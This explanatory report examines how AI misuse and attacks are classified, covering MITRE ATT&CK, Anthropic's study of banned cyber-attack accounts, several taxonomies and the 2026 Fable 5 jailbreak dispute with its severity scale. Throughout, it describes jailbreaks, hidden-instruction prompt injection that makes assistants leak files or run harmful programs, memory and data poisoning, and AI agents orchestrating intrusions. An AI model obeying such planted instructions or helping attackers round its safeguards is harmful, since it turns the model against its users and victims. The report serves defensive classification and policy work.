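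The entry also shows that technique counts depend on who is counting. Guru and colleagues found 30 techniques where MITRE found 26, perhaps because they could see the attackers' activity on Claude, while MITRE worked from published reports. MITRE's list omits three techniques that Guru and colleagues mention. Two of these are forms of lateral movement, the behaviour they found to be the strongest marker of a high-risk account.

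### Changes to ATT&CK since the study

MITRE has changed ATT&CK twice since version 18. It released version 19 on 28 April 2026, about five weeks before Guru and colleagues published their results. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists additions that include techniques for querying public AI services about a target and for generating content such as phishing messages. It cites earlier editions of Google's tracker as a source for both, so company threat reports influence the public catalogue.

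In the same release, MITRE split the defence evasion tactic, which was the largest category in the 832-account study, into "stealth" and "defense impairment". Anyone who repeats the study with a current version of ATT&CK will have to reclassify the original defence evasion observations before comparing the years.

MITRE released version 20 on 13 October. Its totals for corporate networks are five techniques and four sub-techniques higher than those of version 19. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* marks direct and indirect prompt injection as new. A Japanese news article by 三村 (2026), *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, also mentions data theft through AI agents. The additions cover the use of AI in several individual steps, but none appears to cover the orchestration of a whole attack, which is the gap that Guru and colleagues identified. Anthropic reported in June that it was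 discussing the problem with MITRE.

It is unclear whether orchestration should be a technique. Rees describes the ATT&CK matrix as "a vocabulary, not a checklist", and warns students that attackers skip columns and repeat steps. ATT&CK was not meant to record the order of events or who made each decision. Guru and colleagues propose categories that cut across the existing ones, and MITRE could do something similar by grading each campaign's autonomy, much as Anthropic now does.

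Orchestration may also become a less useful way of telling attackers apart. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen GTG-1002's approach among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, and publicly available software now reproduces much of it. *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to 'inflection point,' Google warns* (Geller, 2026) reported a similar warning that Google gave in November. If most serious intrusions soon involve an AI agent that plans and carries out the steps, an orchestration category will describe nearly all of them.

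### What providers can see

The main argument for harm categories is that policymakers need counts, but company threat reports mostly don't supply them. Anthropic states that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. If a report like this contained ten intrusions and two frauds, a reader couldn't tell which was more common. Maier points out that the September report also gives no total number of compromised accounts and no detection rates. He adds that the company has an interest in how the report reads, since it draws attention to how rarely Anthropic's most heavily protected models appear in the cases.

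A provider also sees only its own users. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the attackers in the Mexican campaign used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, so neither company could have reconstructed the whole operation from its own records. If each had reported it separately, a careless reader might have counted two campaigns. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no provider can see how it is used.

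Investigators can fill some of these gaps by starting with evidence from the victim. Gambit Security published an account of the Mexican intrusions in April 2026, and asked another company, Dragos, to help investigate the attack on the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an analysis of more than 350 files and other traces. Such evidence can show that an attacker used several models, but it is slow to collect and depends on the attacker leaving traces.

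Providers often don't learn what happened to the victims either. They learn more when the model is an agent. For example, Anthropic could report that the Russian-aligned group had taken more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, in a campaign where the attackers used AI to extract and organise stolen data. Even so, some outcomes are known only from what the attackers say. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic reports only that the hackers claimed they could control the charging of electric cars at the homes of an energy company's customers.

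Better detection can look like more misuse. Suppose the same 200 low-risk and 250 higher-risk attackers use a model in each half of a year. In the first half, the company catches 100 of the low-risk attackers and 50 of the higher-risk ones, so a third of the accounts it bans are higher-risk. It then improves its detectors and, in the second half, catches 100 low-risk attackers again but 125 higher-risk ones. The higher-risk share of bans rises to 56%, even though the attackers are the same.

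These numbers are invented to match the rise in the 832-account study, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the real rise can be explained this way. Guru and colleagues accept that improved detection may have contributed. They also point to the growing number of attackers who asked for help inside a victim's network, which suggests a real change in behaviour, but better detection of this activity would also raise that number. The study may make later comparisons even harder, because Anthropic has since adjusted its detectors to look for the behaviour of the highest-risk accounts. Anthropic could keep the old detectors running alongside the new ones and compare what they find.

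Counting bypasses would not necessarily be better for policy, because a provider's count has the same blind spots and also rises when detection improves. Supporters of harm categories can fairly say that crime statistics have always had these problems. Police record more burglaries when more victims report them, so criminologists also survey households. The equivalent for AI would be to combine providers' records with those of banks, security firms and victims.

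### Uplift and repair

A count of harms that involved AI can include harms that would have happened without it. Criminals were stealing customer data and demanding ransoms long before they had language models. Anthropic tries to account for this by estimating uplift, which it defines as the boost in capability that AI provides, or how much more harm occurred with AI than would have occurred without it. To estimate uplift, Anthropic considers the speed, scale and depth of an attack. This is difficult because it requires judging what the same attackers would have achieved with their other tools.

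Evidence from an investigation can narrow down what a model enabled. Dragos concluded that current models do not give attackers new capabilities specific to industrial equipment, but can help someone already inside an organisation's office network notice such equipment. This finding is more useful than the label "attack on a water utility". Still, harm counts can be valuable without an estimate of uplift. A government that counts crimes involving guns learns something about where to send police, even if it can't say how many of those crimes would have happened without guns.

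The objection that matters most to developers is that they can't tell from a harm label what to repair. In the GTG-1002 case, the attackers posed as security testers and divided the attack into small tasks. An engineer who knows this can see why judging each request separately may not be enough, but couldn't work that out from the label "espionage" alone.

Supporters of harm categories can answer that developers still need them to decide what to repair first. Research on real misuse has also led to repairs, as when Anthropic expanded its detectors after the 832-account study and began developing ways to recognise attacks in which a model carries out many steps by itself. Anthropic now blocks some requests to its most capable models outright, such as those for ransomware, and sends riskier dual-use work through a programme for verified defenders.

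However, besides the harm, Guru and colleagues had recorded which techniques each attacker asked for and, in the case of GTG-1002, how the attackers had connected the model to its tools. Anthropic could not have designed the new detectors knowing only that 832 accounts belonged under "cyber operations".

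## Taxonomies that record both effects

Several groups have built taxonomies that cover both what happens to a model and what someone does with it. Some classify each case as either an attack on AI or an attack that uses AI. Others label the method and the result separately, so that a developer and a bank could use the same entry.

### Exploiting a model or compromising it

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) divides misuse into two types. Some tactics exploit a model's capabilities, such as using an AI-generated phone call that imitates the US president to discourage people from voting. Others, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, compromise the system itself. To find out how common each type was, the researchers, from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, collected 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They found the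 cases with a tool that monitors social media, blogs and news sites, and through a manual search.

Nearly nine in ten cases exploited the models' capabilities, most often by imitating a real person. The most common goals were to influence public opinion (27%), make money from products and services (21%) and commit fraud (18%). In one fraud, scammers imitated several of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call and got the worker to transfer $25 million.

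Marchal and colleagues describe these figures as shares of cases, but they seem to be shares of tactics, and one case could involve several tactics. The paper's breakdown by goal has 249 entries, 219 for exploiting capabilities and 30 for compromising systems. Twenty-eight of those 30 were research demonstrations. The other two were Nightshade, a tool that lets artists invisibly alter their images to damage any model trained on them, and FreedomGPT, a chatbot that offered uncensored answers. So the sample contained no example of a criminal compromising an AI system to steal money or data.

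There may still have been some. Marchal and colleagues warn that journalists favour sensational stories, that companies may keep attacks private and that jailbreaks could be happening without publicity. They also had to infer many of the goals from news reports. A reporter covering the invented phishing fraud, for example, would probably never learn about the jailbreak, so the case would go into the sample as exploitation alone.

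The sample is also old. Only three of its 249 entries had a cyberattack as their goal, whereas Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, a taxonomy from the security company Sophos, cites several newer cases. The ransomware group The Gentlemen appears to have used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to develop its tools, and leaked chats support this. In 2025, malware called LameHug used an open-weight model to generate commands to run on the computers of Ukrainian government targets. Ukraine's computer emergency team attributed the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian group APT28.

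In these cases, real attackers still mostly exploit models' capabilities, but they clearly get round safeguards as well. Marchal and colleagues could have recorded both tactics for the 2025 espionage campaign, in which the attackers posed as security testers. There seems to be no newer count than theirs, and a list of notable cases can't provide one.

### Malicious use and malicious targeting

Sophos also has two main categories, malicious use of AI and malicious targeting of AI. It divides malicious use by how much of the work the AI does. At the lowest level, a model produces something that a person uses, such as a phishing email. At the next, a model runs during the attack, as in LameHug or a live voice clone. At the highest, an agent carries out an intrusion to achieve a goal that a person has set. Malicious targeting includes poisoning a model, extracting a copy of it and compromising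 software that a coding agent installs.

Sophos separates malicious use from malicious targeting because they call for different defences. Existing security tools can often catch a phishing email or a piece of malware whether or not a model wrote it, so malicious use is largely a problem of volume and speed. Defending against malicious targeting depends more on whether an organisation can trust the models and software it installs. A defender would learn very little from a claim that "AI-related incidents" had risen by 300% if the figure combined the two.

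Sophos intends its taxonomy for the first minutes of an investigation, when a defender needs a quick label, and recommends ATLAS and other schemes for the details. The taxonomy has no category for jailbreaks. A defender dealing with the phishing fraud could label it an AI-generated lure and start work, but the label wouldn't help the chatbot's developer. Sophos also counts fake installers for AI tools as malicious targeting, although the victim is a person looking for software and the attack may not involve a model.

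### Separating attacks from their results

Another approach is to describe the attack and its result separately. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) list eleven attacks by technical method and link each to its impacts in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute. They list each method only once to avoid the repetition in NIST's taxonomy, which lists attacks by objective and so gives model poisoning three different numbers.

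However, the guide describes impacts on the AI system, such as leaked information, a compromised system or exhausted computing resources. Kiribuchi and colleagues match these to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A company can use the guide to identify which attacks threaten its customer records, but not to determine what a jailbreak helped someone do.

*SoK*, the 2026 review of attacks on agents, covers more of the effects on the world. It lists seven attacker goals and groups them into enablers, which give an attacker more power, and outcomes, which do the damage. Gaining extra permissions, planting a lasting backdoor and tampering with the software supply chain are enablers. Leaking data, wasting the owner's resources and committing fraud are outcomes. Bypassing safeguards can be either, depending on whether the attacker stops there.

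An analyst can therefore record a chain of goals. If a fraudster bypassed an agent's safeguards and had it send phishing emails, the bypass would be the enabler and the fraud the outcome. The developer could work on the bypass while the bank worked on the fraud. But the outcomes come from a list of threats to agents, so there is no separate outcome for propaganda, surveillance or weapons work.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), written by staff at Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, starts from the risk instead and lists the mechanisms behind it. Under leakage of personal data, for instance, it distinguishes a model that repeats something a user told it from one that repeats something it memorised in training. The most severe rating starts at a 60% leak rate for information from users but at 30% for memorised training data, because people whose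 details were in the training data may not know they are exposed. An auditor can test each mechanism separately and still report on one risk. However, the scheme puts security and misuse in a single category, so the category name alone would not show whether someone had attacked a model or used one to attack somebody else.

### Five cases sorted both ways

The following invented cases show what each approach can miss.

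| Case | Effect on the model | Effect on the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Jailbreak:** a fraudster gets round a chatbot's refusals and uses its phishing email to rob bank customers | Safeguards bypassed | Customers lose money |
| **Hidden instruction:** text in a document makes an AI assistant send its user's files to a stranger | Instructions overridden | Private files leaked |
| **Open-weight model:** a scammer uses a model that never had safeguards to write false investment advice | None | Investors lose money |
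| **Poisoned model:** a company downloads a tampered model for its office assistant, but discovers the problem before anyone uses it | Behaviour altered | None |
| **Deepfake:** a scammer clones a manager's voice with an ordinary app and asks an employee for a payment | None | The employer loses money |

The open-weight model and the deepfake together cost people money without any attack on an AI system, so a taxonomy based only on effects on the model would leave them out. The company would want to warn others about the poisoned model, but a taxonomy based only on actual harm would not include it.

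The schemes that try to cover both effects differ too:

| Case | Marchal and colleagues | Sophos | Kiribuchi and colleagues | *SoK* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Compromise and exploitation | Malicious use | Prompt injection | Out of scope |
| Hidden instruction | Compromise | Malicious targeting | Prompt injection | Data leak |
| Open-weight model | Exploitation | Malicious use | No entry | Out of scope |
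| Poisoned model | Compromise | Malicious targeting | Poisoning | Supply-chain compromise |
| Deepfake | Exploitation | Malicious use | No entry | Out of scope |

*SoK* excludes three of the cases because it covers only models that use tools, read outside material or act autonomously. Its categories for enablers and outcomes would describe the jailbreak well if the fraudster had used an agent. The Sophos taxonomy can classify every case, but it doesn't record that the jailbreak bypassed the model's safeguards, and none of its subcategories exactly fits the hidden instruction.

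Marchal and colleagues can place all five cases and give the jailbreak both labels. But if the scammer in the open-weight case had used a model that someone had altered to remove its restrictions, the case might count as a compromise, as FreedomGPT did, even though the scammer would have used it in the same way. Marchal and colleagues also record the attacker's goal rather than the result, so a failed fraud and one that took $25 million could get the same labels.

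### What to count, and who should act

Suppose someone posts a new jailbreak online, 40 fraudsters use it, and 300 people lose money. A catalogue of techniques might gain one entry, a developer's list of banned accounts might gain 40, and police records might gain 300 reports. If the developer then fixed the flaw and the fraudsters moved to another model, the list of banned accounts would stop growing while the police records kept growing.

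A catalogue can record the impact of attacks without counting how much harm they do. *Agents of Chaos* records objectives and impacts, but its 284 attacks, drawn from 98 sources, are distinct methods, so two attacks that differ only in objective or impact count as one. If someone reused the hidden instruction's method to make an assistant send payments instead of files, the total would stay at 284. This is sensible for a team choosing defences, since one defence might stop both attacks, but an insurer could not use the total to measure harm.

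Even a consistent count of incidents has to be compared with how much people use the technology. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) draws a comparison with self-driving cars, which can become safer per mile while driving many more miles. McGregor directs the AI Incident Database, which had collected 6,173 reports by May 2026.

Intent matters less when people classify misuse by its effect on the model. A researcher and a fraudster who use the same jailbreak bypass the same safeguard, and the developer has to make the same repair. Artists use Nightshade to poison training data because they want to stop companies from training on their work without permission, so the label "poisoning" is little guide to who is in the wrong.

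Classifying by effect on the world makes intent harder to ignore. McGregor separates misuse, which involves intentional harm, from accidents. Marchal and colleagues also exclude accidents, but their sample includes deliberate uses that were not clearly malicious. In February 2024, for example, two activist groups used AI to recreate the voices of people killed in school shootings to press Congress to act on gun violence. A scammer could clone a voice with the same technology. Whoever classifies such cases has to judge the purpose and whether the people involved consented, which a log of the model's output may not show.

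The label can also determine who receives the report. In the jailbreak case, the developer can repair the safeguard, the bank can stop transfers and the police can look for the fraudster. In the open-weight case, the developer may be unable to withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so banks and police have more to do. The company that found the poisoned model should probably tell whoever published it and other companies that use it. A regulator might want records of all five cases, but mainly to see whether existing rules cover them.

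If an event could count as either a security incident or an accident, a company would also have some incentive to call it a security incident. McGregor observes that companies readily work together on security flaws because the shared information makes their products more secure. Records of accidents can improve products too, but they may also become evidence in a liability case.

Bieringer and colleagues would keep security records separate from other incident records. Five of the nine databases they compared in 2024 covered both attacks on AI and offensive uses of AI, and they argue that a narrower focus would make it easier to draw conclusions about security. Yet their definition of an AI security incident requires both effects. Something must actually or potentially affect the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and this must lead to harm, such as injury or damage to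 property. Requiring harm fits poorly with their decision to include red-team results, which usually harm nobody. It also seems to exclude the poisoned model, which the company caught before it did any harm.

### When the attack is also the harm

The fraudster still had to send the email that the chatbot wrote. With the hidden instruction, nobody has to do anything more once the assistant has read the document. The assistant follows the attacker's instruction by sending the files, so the attack on the model and the harm to the user are the same event.

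*SoK* describes a similar attack on a coding assistant. A user asks the assistant to find and set up a software project. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the project's documentation, and the assistant follows it by running a harmful program. Sophos would presumably treat this as malicious targeting, since the attacker has turned the agent against its user. But the attacker has also used an AI agent to break into a computer, which sounds a lot like malicious use.

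Sophos' categories show how hard it is to separate malicious use from malicious targeting. Sophos lists the hijacking of a company's AI workflow to send malicious content to users under malicious use, even though the attacker must first compromise an AI system. A defender could reasonably classify the same incident as malicious targeting. Giving the incident both labels would avoid the problem, provided that anyone adding up the totals counted it only once.

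With agents, an attack and its harm can also be weeks apart. *Agents of Chaos* explains that an attacker can plant false information in an agent's memory, where it has no effect until the agent retrieves it. If an attacker did this in March and the agent made a fraudulent payment in May, an investigator who looked only at the May session might think the agent had simply made a mistake. The investigator would need older records to discover the attack.

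*Agents of Chaos* excludes attacks whose only effect is an undesirable text response. This gives the review a clear boundary, but it leaves out cases where a chatbot writes a phishing email that a person then uses to steal money.

### NIST's workshop report

On 2 November 2026, NIST published IR 8621, a report on a workshop that more than 400 people attended in May. The report covers both cyberattacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST had announced the workshop as a response to incidents in which AI systems are "both targets and sources of risk", but its sessions covered attacks separately from misuse and malfunction.

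At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon, who both work at NIST, proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management* (2026). "AI under attack" covers incidents that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of related systems and information. "Misuse or malfunction" covers other harm from the use or failure of AI, so it includes both a criminal who gets help from a model and a model that encourages a user's delusions. Unlike McGregor, they did not separate the categories by intent.

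The hidden instruction and the poisoned model would fall under "AI under attack", and the open-weight model and the deepfake under misuse. The jailbreak is harder to place, because Raunak and Cihon give adversarial inputs as an example of an attack and criminal assistance as an example of misuse. NIST's taxonomy lists misuse enablement separately from availability, integrity and privacy, which suggests that the jailbreak belongs under misuse. McGregor would call it a security incident if a company hosts the model and does not intend it to answer such requests. On that view, a phishing email would involve a security incident if the fraudster jailbroke a commercial chatbot to write it, but only misuse if the fraudster used an open-weight model without safeguards.

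Raunak and Cihon proposed starting with two separate projects. One would update cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI, and the other would produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, with particular attention to national security and public safety. A fraud of $84,000 might be too small to get much attention in the second project.

IR 8621 identifies further work that could serve both, including better evidence collection and information sharing. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents, consider new resources for model developers, and clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. In the case of the hidden instruction, the developer trained the model that followed it, the deployer gave the assistant a way to send files, and the user asked it to read the document. An investigator might need records from all three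 to establish what happened.

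## Rating a jailbreak by the harm it makes possible

A taxonomy can record that someone bypassed a model's safeguards without indicating how serious the bypass was. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one bypass was, and the public lost access to Anthropic's newest model for almost three weeks. Anthropic then proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks by what they let an attacker do.

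### The Claude Fable 5 episode

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, could use it. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

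The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, announced a jailbreak on the day of the release. Its red-team lead, Xander Davies, wrote that the team had needed only a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). After two more days of testing, the jailbreak sometimes also worked on multi-step tasks.

Amazon's researchers had also got past Fable 5's safeguards, and on the evening of 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about their report. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked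 for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes this as the first time the government had used such powers to restrict an AI model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that a US official had confirmed the directive, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published it. The public therefore knew its terms mainly from Anthropic.

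The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

### A dispute about severity

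Both sides accepted that Amazon had reported a way around the safeguards. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The administration called this a national security threat. One official told Axios that the government did not see other models as such threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had dismissed the report as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

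Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on 12 June, called the finding a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop every leading company from releasing new ones. Anthropic's account of 30 June mentioned the exploit code, which the first statement had not, and added that every model the company had tested could write the same code, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it.

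The two sides seem to have compared different things. The official compared Mythos with other companies' models, so any gap in Fable 5's safeguards could give access to an unusually capable hacking tool. Anthropic compared the output people had obtained through the gap with what other models would produce. Both comparisons could be accurate. An official might also have reasonably taken a small gap as a sign that someone would soon find a larger one, since Davies had reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. It is not clear whether that affected the decision.

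Anthropic responds that its classifiers deliberately block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Someone who gets past a classifier may therefore get answers only to the harmless requests in this "safety margin". According to Anthropic, the jailbreaks reported by the end of June were of this kind.

Anthropic has sometimes made severity part of its definition of a jailbreak. When a researcher publicly claimed a different jailbreak of Fable 5, the company told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must give meaningful help with high-risk activities, such as developing bioweapons. Amazon's finding would hardly count under that definition. Yet Anthropic later called the finding a "reported bypass", in a post where it used "bypass" and "jailbreak" as synonyms.

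### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic outlined four criteria for rating jailbreaks on 30 June and published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, a few days later. It is working on the scale with Microsoft, Google, other Glasswing partners and Amazon, whose report had set off the dispute. The scale has four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
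|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many distinct tasks or targets the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
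| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise a jailbreak supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how much expertise with language models an attacker needs to use it. A jailbreak that takes a language model specialist 200 attempts but then produces work most professional hackers couldn't do would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick out the one good answer in ten still needs hacking expertise.

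A rater first scores capability gain from 0 to 4. If the score is 0, the rater stops and classes the jailbreak as CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise the rater scores the other three axes and adds up all four. The total gives a provisional level of CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Anthropic's examples of the two extremes. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and getting a model to produce a harmless example from common tutorials is CJS-0.

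Raters may raise the provisional level if they think the total understates the danger, but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough on its own to need a response, the developer has no quick way to fix the flaw, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when someone combines it with another.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores is consistent with this if each point multiplies the danger. If each point tripled the danger, for example, a jailbreak scoring three points higher than another would be 27 times as dangerous (3 × 3 × 3). Anthropic has not specified a multiple, so nobody can use the levels to calculate expected losses.

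On the CJS scale, a zero for capability gain cancels the other scores, unlike a zero on any other axis. Because of this rule, which the risk score in Anthropic's study of banned accounts did not have, the scale measures uplift more than harm. A jailbreak that helped someone break into a hospital's computers could lead to terrible damage, but it would still be rated CJS-0 if a free scanner would have worked just as well.

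### The Log4Shell example

In an appendix, Anthropic illustrates the rule with a hypothetical case in which someone jailbreaks a model so that it finds Log4Shell. This serious flaw in widely used logging software became public in December 2021.

Two of the three entries are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found Log4Shell then. The jailbreak would have given an attacker something new, so it scores above zero for capability gain and the rater goes on to the other axes. In the third entry, someone does the same thing today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell. Capability gain is therefore 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model's behaviour is the same in all three entries, and the rating changes only because other tools can now find Log4Shell.

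A technique that could find only Log4Shell would also score 0 for breadth, because it works on one vulnerability. In 2021 this would have lowered the total, even though the flaw put a huge number of systems at risk. The raters could have corrected for that by raising the final level, since Anthropic gives a new and critical flaw in widely used software as one reason to do so.

A CJS rating therefore needs a date, and a catalogue that copied one would have to recheck it from time to time. Amazon's finding shows how quickly tools can catch up. If Anthropic's tests were right, less capable models could already match the reported output in June, so the finding would have been CJS-0 from the start. Anthropic designed the scale after the dispute, and its first step settles the dispute in Anthropic's favour, which a sceptic could hold against it. The step is still sensible, and an official who doubted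 the answer could have checked it by giving the same task to other models.

### The axes proposed by CNAS

CNAS published its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Universality is whether a jailbreak works for one request, for many in one field or across several fields. Depth is whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, and diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

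| Question | CJS scale | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the output help an attacker? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work for? | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, across fields |
| How long a task can it sustain? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much work does an attack still take? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Who can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

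Depth would have captured the change Davies reported from single answers to multi-step tasks. An attacker whose jailbreak fails after one answer still has to do most of an intrusion, but an agent might do it if the jailbreak lasts for hours. Raters using the CJS scale could reflect some of this under ease of weaponization, since they are supposed to give higher scores when the model does more of the work.

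CNAS focused mainly on who should assess jailbreaks, and did not propose numbers or a formula. It recommended the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US Commerce Department. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry, rate it and then choose a response, from a patch to cutting off public access. The government would also decide what to disclose.

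### How publishing can raise a rating

Suppose a researcher spends four months finding a jailbreak and tells only the developer. The jailbreak scores 0 for discoverability. If the researcher then posts it on a public forum, it gets the full score, and the extra points could move it up a level even though neither the model nor what the jailbreak can make it do has changed.

Publishing the vulnerability that the model found tends to lower the jailbreak's rating. Once the details are public, scanners start to detthe vulnerability, and a jailbreak that finds it no longer gives attackers anything new, as happened in the Log4Shell example. Publishing the jailbreak itself tends to raise the rating, so someone deciding what to publish should consider the two separately.

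Severity also matters to people deciding whether to publish a jailbreak at all. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that develops standard tests for AI, recommends that they consider how severe a weakness is, whether it works on other systems and whether anyone can patch it. A CJS rating from before publication would mislead them, because it would include a low discoverability score that would no longer apply after publication. They would do better to rate the jailbreak as if it were already public.

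CNAS would treat publishing the prompt itself as wider diffusion than openly publishing the technique. Anthropic does not make this distinction in its description of discoverability, so a paper that explained an approach in general terms might count as much as a working prompt.

The June outline based discoverability on how much specialist knowledge an attacker would need and whether the technique was already online. The fuller draft added that a jailbreak scores 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A developer could therefore lower a rating without fixing anything by persuading the finder to stay quiet, for instance through a reporting programme with a confidentiality agreement. Confidentiality does make an attack less likely, at least for a while, but it does not stop someone else from finding the same technique. The draft also gave the maximum score to a technique so easy to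 find that it might as well be public, and did not explain how to score one that is both easy to find and confidential.

### Who decides what attackers already have

The rating depends most on the baseline, the tools attackers are assumed to have already. Suppose three companies release equally capable models in March, and someone finds a jailbreak for each. Each company could include the other two jailbroken models in the baseline and give the jailbreak of its own model a capability gain of 0, even though attackers can now do something they could not do in February.

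One solution would be to count only what other models do without a jailbreak. Anthropic made that comparison in its 12 June statement, but its draft scale refers more loosely to comparable resources that are publicly deployed. The difference matters because some models are much easier to jailbreak than others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. If a $300 jailbreak of Gemini counts as an existing tool, Google's weak safeguards make a jailbreak of Fable 5 look less serious. But excluding it would make the scale overstate what the Fable 5 jailbreak adds for an attacker with $300.

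Developers also rate jailbreaks of their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model's September update, lists the four axes and reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5. This doesn't rule out a high-severity one.

The most detailed evidence in the card comes from Trajectory Labs, a contractor that tried for about 74 hours, using more than 6,500 requests, to get Fable 5.1 to help exploit known vulnerabilities. It reported 11 candidate breaks, but Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that all 11 consisted of requests its policy allows. Four sessions ended in a working exploit, each with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic wrote that it expected less capable models to do about as well on their own, which would mean little or no capability gain. That is plausible given what Anthropic had found in June, but it is an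 expectation from the company with the most to gain from a low rating. The card does not assign CJS levels to the candidates, so outsiders have no ratings to dispute.

Anthropic had also changed its policy by then. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, so much of what Amazon's researchers obtained in June might no longer require a jailbreak. Such a change affects a severity rating less than it affects a count of bypasses, provided the rater measured capability gain honestly.

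CNAS's proposal would take the assessment away from the developer, but a government rating would have problems too. The government acted in June without publishing any assessment, and officials under pressure may give a high rating to avoid being blamed for an attack. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is useful outside evidence about the safeguards in general, but it does not show how serious Amazon's finding was.

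### Whether raters would agree

People and software disagree even about the simpler question of whether a jailbreak has worked. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automated methods of judging this and found that their rates of agreement with human judges differed substantially, even when the methods used the same underlying model. Two of the best, StrongReject and JADES, divide the judgement into smaller questions, which supports scoring separate axes, as Anthropic does. But a CJS rater also has to estimate what an attacker could have done otherwise, and neither Anthropic's proposal nor CNAS's came with a test of whether independent raters would reach the same answer.

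Adding the scores can also rank a jailbreak that gives attackers little new capability above one that gives them much more. A jailbreak that helps beginners slightly might score 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the other three axes, for a total of 7. Another might let experts find flaws that no other tool can find, but total only 4, all for capability gain, because it is narrow, laborious and secret. Raters could move the second jailbreak up, but the floor rule would stop them from moving the first down. A team on call at night can reasonably accept overrating a few jailbreaks to avoid missing a bad one, but a government deciding whether to take a model offline might want to be able to lower ratings as well as raise them.

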